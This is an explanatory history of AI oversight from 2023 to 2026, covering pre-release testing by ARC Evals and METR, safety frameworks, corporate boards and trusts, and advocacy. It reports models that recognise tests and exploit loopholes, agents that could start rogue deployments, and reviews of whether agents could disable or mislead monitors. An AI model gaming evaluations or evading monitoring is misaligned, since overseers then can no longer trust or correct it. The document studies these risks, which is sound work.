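OpenAI and Anthropic gave ARC Evals early access to GPT-4 and Claude before releasing them in March 2023, according to Koessler and Schuett (2023) in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*. ARC Evals tested whether the models could copy themselves to new computers and acquire money and other resources, because people would have trouble switching off a model that could do both. Its researchers connected each model to a program that gave it a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet. The program carried out each action the model chose and returned the result, and the model then chose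 its next action. A person watched and could step in.

Neither model came close to surviving on its own. In the team's fuller experiment, published later that year, agents built on GPT-4 and Claude completed only the easiest of 12 tasks, though they made some progress on harder ones. The researchers thought casual users were unlikely to build dangerous agents from these models, but warned that better-designed agents might do more.

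OpenAI gave ARC Evals no way to fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks) and no access to the final version, which could handle longer texts. This limited what the team could learn. In its published description, OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and does not say how long they lasted.

ARC Evals also had no right to publish its findings. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and nobody formally expected its results to affect the companies' decisions about release, according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. If the team had found something alarming and OpenAI had released GPT-4 anyway, the public might never have known. ARC Evals did publish a short note about the tests on 17 March 2023, as METR records, presumably with the companies' permission. METR later asked people not to say that it had "audited" either model.

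### Government testing institutes

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The United States created a counterpart, now called CAISI. In November 2024 the two published a joint assessment of a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release. They did the same for OpenAI's o1 the following month.

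Government testers are publicly funded and can draw on secret information about weapons and cyberattacks. But the American companies gave them access voluntarily, as they did with METR, and neither institute could block a release.

The tests have become less reliable. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models more often recognise when someone is testing them, and more often exploit loopholes in the tests. A model that behaves well in a test may therefore behave differently in use, and testers may miss a dangerous ability.

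### How a frontier safety framework works

A test achieves little if the developer can decide afterwards what counts as a bad result. A frontier safety framework is meant to prevent this by settling the matter in advance. It usually has four parts:

- a capability threshold, which describes an ability that would make a model dangerous
- a test that shows whether a model may have that ability
- the safeguards that the developer must have in place if it does
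- a promise not to release the model, or not to go on training it, until those safeguards are ready

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, has a threshold for models that could significantly help someone with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet averaged 25%, while those who could also use Opus 4 averaged 63%.

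Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. It installed software that screens conversations for dangerous questions about weapons and blocks the answers, and it strengthened its security against theft of the model's parameters. Without these safeguards, the policy would have required Anthropic to hold the model back. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices serious help with weapons.

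A model can also become dangerous during training, between one test and the next. Anthropic's original 2023 policy addressed this using "effective compute", the compute used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. Anthropic promised to test a model each time its effective compute had grown fourfold, and to make the tests sensitive enough to flag any model that could become dangerous with up to six times as much. A model that passed would therefore need more than six times its effective compute to become dangerous, and Anthropic would test it again at four times, leaving a safety margin of at least 1.5 times (6/4).

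The calculation assumes that dangerous abilities grow as smoothly with compute as loss does, but some abilities appear suddenly in larger models. Anthropic was relying on this assumption where a mistake would be most serious.

### From METR's proposal to the Seoul commitments

METR says it prototyped the idea of tying a developer's safeguards to the measured abilities of its models. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the general case for them a week later. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework.

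Later that month, 16 companies signed the safety commitments at the Seoul summit. They promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them. METR's idea had gone from one company's policy to an international agreement in eight months, much faster than safety organisations had achieved anything comparable before. METR says on its *Careers* page that most major developers have now adopted such a policy.

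Experts already supported the practices that these frameworks require. In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Oxford, invited 92 experts from AGI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 possible safety practices, and 51 replied. Koessler and Schuett report that 98% of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed that AGI companies should assess a model's risks before releasing it. Slightly fewer, 94%, thought companies should also do this before training it, and 98% supported having outsiders audit models.

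These figures show that outside testing was not a fringe demand, since some of the experts worked for the companies concerned. But GovAI chose whom to invite, and people who cared about safety were probably more likely to reply. It is also easier to agree that a company should assess a risk than on how much risk should stop a release.

The Seoul commitments were vaguer about outside testing than the experts had been. Companies agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", so a signatory could meet this commitment without letting an outsider test a model. A commenter on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a critical online review of the companies' practices, called this wording "quite soft".

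### Missed and weakened promises

The Seoul signatories had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish their frameworks. About 20 companies had signed by then, but in December 2025 METR could list only twelve developers with a published framework. Developers with frameworks also sometimes fell short of expectations. Google, for example, made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published no safety information about it until about three weeks later.

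Some developers changed their safety rules shortly before the rules would have applied. In May 2025, days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for the model so that the company's defences no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing it. A safety framework is supposed to prevent a developer from deciding that a standard is unrealistic just as a release is due, though Anthropic could argue that its earlier standard was unrealistic.

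The promise to stop also became weaker. In October 2024, Anthropic revised its policy to say that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025. If every leading developer has such a clause, the least careful one can free all the others to lower their safeguards.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its unilateral promise to pause. Its new policy separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts many of the strictest safeguards in the second group. Anthropic said it would instead publish a plan for improving its safety work, issue regular reports on the risks of its models, and have outsiders review some of those reports.

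Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It argued that pausing while less careful developers carried on might make the world less safe, because those developers would set the pace and Anthropic could no longer do research on the most capable models. Its tests also often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others that the danger was real. Some of the security it had promised for later models would be almost impossible without government help, and governments had done less than it had hoped. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

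Critics replied that Anthropic was abandoning the promise just as it began to matter. The promise was easy to keep in 2023, because no model was near a dangerous threshold. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft of the new policy, told TIME that the change showed safety methods were not keeping up with what models could do. He also worried that without fixed thresholds the danger might grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

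The 2013 race model partly supports Anthropic, since a fully careful team in it will often lose to one that cuts corners. But Anthropic's promise was also meant to influence other developers. By withdrawing it, Anthropic signalled to them that a leading developer no longer considered such a promise realistic. Anthropic was probably right that it couldn't make AI safe by pausing on its own, but it should have seen this in 2023, when it already had several well-funded competitors.

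Frameworks have still affected some decisions, including OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra under its Preparedness Framework. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI also applied the idea to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be "safety cases" like those used in aviation, which set out the evidence that a system is safe enough. OpenAI admitted that nobody could yet make them as rigorous for AI. California already requires large developers to publish frameworks and New York will from 2027, but companies still decide most of what the frameworks contain.

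### METR's assessment of four companies

By 2026 evaluators were also studying how developers used unreleased models inside their own offices.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot that ran from 16 February to 16 March with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access unlike any that ARC Evals had in 2023. Each let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chains of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. They also shared information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how quickly their models were improving.

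METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without any person's knowledge or permission. It considered whether the agents had the ability to do this (means), whether they had some tendency to try (motive), and whether safeguards were weak enough to let them succeed (opportunity). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but not the ability to make one that could withstand a serious effort to shut it down. It expected such deployments to become much harder to stop in the following months.

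METR wrote a private report for each company and then one public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They could still remove information about themselves, and METR disclosed a removal only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. Until a company approved the information it was sharing, it could also drop out without METR telling anyone. Readers therefore cannot know whether a fifth company joined and then left because it disliked what METR was finding.

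### The review of OpenAI's monitoring

OpenAI uses an automated system to watch its internal AI agents for signs that they are acting against their instructions. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), David Rein of METR and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research describe how they looked for weaknesses in this system. Their review ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026.

OpenAI gave them access to its internal code and documents, and to the monitors' instructions and settings. They interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers, estimated how much of the agents' work the system covered, and considered whether an agent could disable or mislead it. They found several gaps and described them to OpenAI's researchers and security staff in a private 61-page report.

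OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws in the system it was using, but Rein and Kaufman had not checked the fixes, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published a week after the review, describes a system with several layers. Probes look for warning signs in a model's internal activity, AI reviewers and investigators examine suspicious behaviour, and people respond to what they find. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra.

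The review probably contributed to these changes. However, OpenAI had already begun to change the system before the three weeks were over, and Rein and Kaufman did not assess that work. Public evidence therefore does not show which improvements OpenAI would have made without the review.

A METR employee had carried out a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic earlier in the year, after an Anthropic employee suggested it, and found several new vulnerabilities there too. Both companies had a selfish reason to welcome this help, because a rogue agent could badly damage the company that runs it. Accepting reviews that might delay a profitable model would be stronger evidence of a company's goodwill.

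### Can these evaluators be independent?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that all leading developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Anthropic soon gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), such evaluators should know how tests can go wrong and should not own shares in the companies they assess. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

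Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot send its supervisor away. METR had only about 35 employees, while Anthropic had thousands. METR had also acknowledged that some of its staff had strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with some of them. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties would have to refuse the job.

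Gyges also questioned METR's finances. METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise cost it a great deal. Some of its money is also indirectly connected to Anthropic. METR received $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND that Coefficient Giving had funded. Coefficient's main funders own part of Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, Coefficient's former chief executive, now works there.

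To limit these problems, METR relies on donations, refuses any from employees of leading AI companies, and says it discloses any conflicts of interest it cannot remove. Free use of models is hard to avoid, because nobody can test a model without running it. Gyges is right that METR would not meet the standards for a financial auditor, but a group with no connections to the industry would have trouble finding people who understand these systems well enough to assess them.

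METR's dependence on companies for access is a bigger problem than its funding. It could find other donors, but only Anthropic can let it study Anthropic's unreleased models. One reader of METR's report on the four companies commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR admits that the need for good relationships affected the report. It set a fairly high bar for objecting when a company removed information, left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

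This makes METR less useful for deciding which developer is most careful, since that requires the comparisons it avoided. But it has criticised companies in public, and its reviews have sometimes changed what companies publish. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research, then issued an updated review reflecting changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

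A disagreement over Anthropic's next risk report shows how access to unpublished material can help outside reviewers. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's best estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

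In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought the models might already have passed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Without an outside reviewer, the public would have known only that the speed-up was less than twofold.

How much METR could publish varied between reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review or removed any part of it, though it did neither. For METR's study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, published two weeks later, the company could remove only non-public information. METR could tell readers when Anthropic had done so and whether the conclusions depended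 on the missing material, and it disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence. METR had assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the study, according to Bot Mutiny, so very few people outside the company have seen that evidence.

METR has reasons to avoid critical findings, so the ones it does make are good evidence. Its reassuring findings are weaker evidence, especially when readers cannot see the basis for them. A law giving evaluators a right of access would reduce this problem, since a developer could no longer shut out an evaluator it disliked.

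Even a fully independent evaluator would lack agreed rules to apply, though. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk of "auditing" AI companies. She points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to be proved wrong. A model may also do well on a behavioural test only because its training taught it to pass such tests. Evaluators therefore have to rely on their own judgement, and she wants companies to publish much more of the evidence so that others can judge it too.

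## 2023 to 2026: boards, trusts and employees as checks on OpenAI and Anthropic

Outside evaluators need a developer's permission to study its models, but directors don't, because they are legally in charge of the company. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave control of their boards to people who were supposed to put the mission ahead of profit. OpenAI's directors used this power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days.

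### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In 2023 the board of a non-profit controlled OpenAI's commercial company. Investors had no votes, including Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion. The directors chose their own successors and could, by majority vote, dismiss the chief executive or a fellow director. The six directors were Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo of the website Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, formerly of Open Philanthropy.

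On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner removed Altman as chief executive and from the board, and removed Brockman as chairman. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples.

Toner gave more detailed reasons in 2024, saying that the board had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about safety procedures. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had sent the other three a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The directors acted because they thought they could not supervise a chief executive who controlled what they knew, not because they wanted to stop a particular dangerous model.

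Brockman resigned the same day. On Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. The letter said that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal. By Tuesday night Altman had his job back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

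The board's decision failed without a court overturning it, because the staff could leave and Microsoft already had the data centres and a licence to OpenAI's technology. The staff also had money at stake, since the crisis put in doubt a sale of employees' shares that OpenAI had been arranging at a company valuation of about $86 billion.

According to the staff letter, the directors had told OpenAI's managers that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. This was a defensible reading of the Charter, which put humanity's interests ahead of investors'. But destroying the company would have achieved little, because the same people would have continued the same work at Microsoft without a non-profit to supervise them.

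The directors also had no successor whom the staff would accept, and they explained too little about their decision. Toner said they had told almost nobody in advance because they expected Altman to undermine them if he found out. A detailed public explanation might have divided the staff, though probably not enough to save the board. Sutskever testified that the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. That would have been close to the Charter's promise to assist a careful rival, but the talks failed.

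The old board won some concessions. Altman returned without a board seat and accepted an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. In March 2024, WilmerHale concluded that the board had fired him because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety or the pace of development. It found that the board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, and Altman rejoined the board.

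### The Superalignment team

Four months before the crisis, OpenAI made its most specific promise about safety research. In July 2023 it set up the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much more intelligent than people. OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this work.

With that wording, OpenAI promised less than a fifth of its computing power in later years. If its total grew tenfold, for example, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 2% of the new total. OpenAI also did not say how much the team would get each year, so outsiders could not tell whether it was on schedule.

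The team's best-known experiment used a weak model to train a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. GPT-4, trained on answers from a GPT-2-level model, performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This was much better than its supervisor, though not as good as it could have been with correct answers.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI closed the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received its promised share of computing power and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

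More safety staff left during 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April, estimated that about half of the 30 or so people working on AGI safety had left by August. These departures harmed OpenAI's reputation and helped its competitors. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. But the departures also left fewer people inside OpenAI to object to its decisions.

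### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

The public might have heard more from former employees if OpenAI had not restricted what they could say. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he said his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

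Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that he had not known about the clause and that it embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and had his signature on them. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. This was a quick and clear success, probably because the terms were hard to defend and OpenAI lost little by dropping them.

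In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that the law mostly protects employees who report illegal acts, whereas many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body
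- support a culture of open criticism
- not punish people who go public after other methods have failed

The letter asked companies to protect critics, but those protections would not have given critics a say in company decisions. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff had forced the board to give in because nearly all of them threatened to leave at once. People worried about safety were a much smaller group. Many more AI employees signed a letter in July 2026, but even they appealed to the government for help.

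### The campaign against OpenAI's conversion

In late 2024 OpenAI planned to free its commercial company from the non-profit's control. The non-profit would receive shares in the company and become a well-funded charity. OpenAI said it needed a more conventional structure to raise enough money. Investors had put in $6.6 billion that October on terms that let them ask for their money back if OpenAI did not complete the change within two years.

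The youth-led AI policy group Encode filed a legal brief against OpenAI's restructuring plan in December 2024, and 12 former OpenAI employees filed another in April 2025. They said the company's leaders had used the non-profit's control to recruit people who cared about the mission. A coalition of Californian charities wanted the state to protect the value of the non-profit's assets. Not For Private Gain argued in an open letter that no sum of money could make up for losing control of a company that might build AGI.

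These groups directed much of their effort at the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who are responsible for protecting charitable assets. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control after all, and said it had listened to civic leaders and both attorneys general. The states' legal power was probably decisive, since the campaigners could not have blocked the conversion by themselves. But the campaigners had given the attorneys general detailed arguments and public support for using that power.

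OpenAI completed a revised reorganisation on 28 October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and the sole right to appoint its directors. In return for not objecting, the two states obtained several safety terms:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.
- A safety committee of the Foundation can order precautions, and can stop the release of a model.
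- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's.
- Within a year, the Foundation must have at least two directors who are not also directors of the company.

These terms are stronger than OpenAI's own safety rules, because the company can't drop them whenever a competitor releases something dangerous. But at the time of the reorganisation, Altman and every other Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The Foundation's stake in the company was worth about $130 billion, so stopping a valuable product could reduce the money available for its charitable work.

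During the dispute, OpenAI sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to at least seven non-profit groups that had criticised it, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project, a small watchdog. A sheriff's deputy delivered one to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer. In it, OpenAI demanded private messages about a Californian AI safety bill as well as its own reorganisation.

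OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Elon Musk, who was suing it, was funding the groups. This was a reasonable question to ask Encode, which had filed its brief in Musk's case, but it does not explain why OpenAI requested messages about the bill. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that the subpoenas didn't "seem great". Answering a subpoena can be expensive for a group with few staff, so the subpoenas may have discouraged other critics.

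### Musk's lawsuit

Musk had asked for far more than the attorneys general obtained. He wanted the court to undo the reorganisation, dismiss Altman and Brockman, and make OpenAI and Microsoft give up as much as $180 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

In May 2026, an advisory jury rejected Musk's claims against OpenAI. Its nine members took less than two hours to agree unanimously that he had sued too late (Michigan Public, 2026). The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted their verdict and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because whether he had sued in time was a question of fact, according to DW.

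Musk could afford years of litigation, but he lost because of a deadline. The attorneys general won lasting terms without going to trial.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders planned a check on their own company from the beginning, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* traces it to investment documents from 2021. The trust, which the company described publicly in 2023, has five seats for people with no financial stake in Anthropic. It exists to serve Anthropic's stated mission, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic intended the trust to deal with extreme cases rather than everyday business, for example by making sure that leaders checked new models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to release them first.

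Important parts of the trust's rules were private for years, like those of the ethics board that Google promised DeepMind. Anthropic eventually published the trust agreement with the documents for its stock market listing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes the trust's powers. The trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove most of the company's directors. The filing gives it no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The company must give the trust advance notice of certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Trustees can also ask for information, but the company may withhold some of it, for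 instance to protect customers' secrets.

A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power before.

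The founders need very little of the company's stock to keep this power. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each holds about 240 million ordinary shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. The seven therefore own about 10% together. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company and the same 50.1% of the vote.

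If no majority of the founders agrees on how to use the Class F share, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. The share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

### The trust's independence

Anthropic said in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. The trust did so in April 2026 by appointing Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. But Jay Kreps, another director chosen by the trust, resigned in May, and in October the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that his seat was still empty. This left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and under the rules at the time Dario Amodei could break a tie. The trust therefore kept its working majority for only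 about a month, because it was slow to fill one seat.

The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, after consulting the company. The first five included Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, the head of RAND. Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest, and Christiano left the following April for a job at the American government's AI safety institute, as an update to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* records. By late October 2026 there were four trustees:

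- Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

None of the trustees is mainly known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looked like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Such a body may be able to catch a dishonest executive, but the trustees will need outside help to judge a technical argument that a model is safe.

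Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, which owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic's trustees own none in the company they oversee, but they may hope to work there. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left the trust to become an Anthropic executive (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that he acted improperly. But a trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason to avoid quarrelling with its managers. Barring trustees from joining the company for several years after they leave the trust would remove that reason.

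The trust's terms can also change. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023) describes the original rules, which Morley and his colleagues had helped to write as Anthropic's lawyers. The trustees could agree to changes with the shareholders or, until the trust gained its majority, with the directors. A large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic defended this as a safeguard for an experimental arrangement and said the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. Critics replied that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything the shareholders disliked.

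After the 2026 filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders could overrule the trust if the employees supported them. Anthropic's employees receive a special class of stock that votes only on certain matters, and they lose it if they join a rival. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's founders and staff could overrule the trust by voting, without threatening to leave as OpenAI's staff did. The employees could also protect the trust by refusing to side with the founders.

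### Who can remove whom

The two companies' arrangements differ most in who can remove directors and who can enforce the rules.

| | OpenAI in November 2023 | OpenAI after October 2025 | Anthropic under its 2026 filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes directors | a majority of the directors | the OpenAI Foundation | the trust, for most seats |
| Dismisses the chief executive | the non-profit's board | the company's board | the company's board |
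| Chooses the overseers | the existing directors | the Foundation's directors | the trustees |
| Overseer's stake in the company | none for the non-profit's independent directors | about 26% | none |
| Can enforce the arrangement | state attorneys general | state attorneys general | the company and some large shareholders |

Anthropic's trust could have its directors dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. But it could not remove him from the board, because the founders' share lets them choose who holds his seat. He would also keep his part of the founders' 50.1% of the vote. Anthropic's founders are therefore better protected than Altman was, since he lost both his job and his board seat in one day.

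OpenAI's agreements with the two states give it an outside enforcer that Anthropic lacks. Morley and colleagues wrote that Anthropic and groups of long-standing shareholders could enforce the trust, but did not describe such a right for the public. Although KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's directors would have to follow the company's public benefit provisions even if someone with other aims obtained the trust's share, those provisions would still need an enforcer.

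### What would test Anthropic's arrangement

The trust has not publicly overruled Anthropic's managers. In February 2026, when the company dropped its promise to pause, the trust did not yet have a majority on the board, and it did not publicly object. It may have agreed with the decision, argued against it in private, or been unwilling to resist.

Appointing a director whom the founders oppose would be a small test of the trust's independence. According to KSL, Anthropic has used an exemption for companies with a controlling shareholder to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors. The trust is free to choose someone other than the committee's nominee.

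A decision about automated research would be a much harder test. According to Mowshowitz, the filing says that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. If the trust's directors thought this work had become too dangerous and ordered a halt, the founders might resist, the share price would probably fall, and other developers would offer the staff jobs. OpenAI's board could not survive that kind of pressure in 2023. Anthropic's trustees would have a better chance if they had explained their reasons in advance, agreed on a new chief executive and won over much of the staff.

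## 2023 to 2026: open letters, ratings, protests and legislation

Evaluators can study a developer only if it gives them access, and trustees can be outvoted or outlasted. From 2023, several safety organisations stopped relying on developers' cooperation and tried to get governments and the public to restrain the developers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) changed most. After years of trying to persuade AI researchers, it wanted governments to stop anyone from building AI more capable than people.

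### MIRI's change of strategy

In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue it as their main work. They spent the next two years looking for a better plan.

MIRI explained its new plan at the start of 2024. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and made it seem more likely that AGI would need few or no new ideas. In an autumn 2023 poll, its researchers' median forecast was that AGI would arrive in nine years. The public had also been more receptive than MIRI expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in TIME for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, and his article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. At a US Senate forum attended by MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, the majority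 leader began by asking everyone for their probability of doomsday. Ten years earlier, Yudkowsky had doubted that politicians could understand the dangers of AI.

MIRI now wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. Failing that, it wanted governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided to. It thought even this was very unlikely to save humanity, but knew of no plan more likely to work.

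MIRI also decided to ask for everything it wanted. Several people had advised it to be more diplomatic, but MIRI answered in its May 2024 communications strategy that many other organisations already took that approach, often while agreeing with MIRI in private. It feared that ordinary political bargaining would reduce any law to an ineffective compromise, and thought politicians would pass a strong enough law only if they really understood the danger. It planned a short book for general readers, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025 as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It left protests to other groups, though some of its staff took part in them.

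Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, disagreed with the change. She thought MIRI was best at research, and expected to achieve more by influencing decision-makers at the laboratories than by hoping for substantial regulation in the next one to three years. She was right that no government would halt AI development in that time. Developers had also adopted safety frameworks after METR worked with them, which is the kind of influence she had in mind. But three American states passed laws on frontier AI within those three years.

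Readers of the two documents raised other objections. One complained that MIRI made confident claims about how AI would end the world, but almost no predictions that anyone could check beforehand. Another pointed to Yudkowsky's mistaken expectations about small teams and computing power. These are good reasons to doubt MIRI's confidence but weaker reasons to oppose an off switch, since the first critic put the chance of catastrophe below 20%, and even a 5% chance would justify having one.

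A third reader worried that if researchers seemed to make progress on alignment, MIRI might lose too much credibility to warn people about anything else, because it had told everyone that alignment was too hard to solve in time. A member of MIRI's staff replied that MIRI should say what it believed, and that people should trust it less if it turned out to be wrong.

### Three public statements

The Future of Life Institute had made a similar change. It had not asked anyone to slow down in its 2015 open letter, but in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, it published another letter asking all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists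 in the world.

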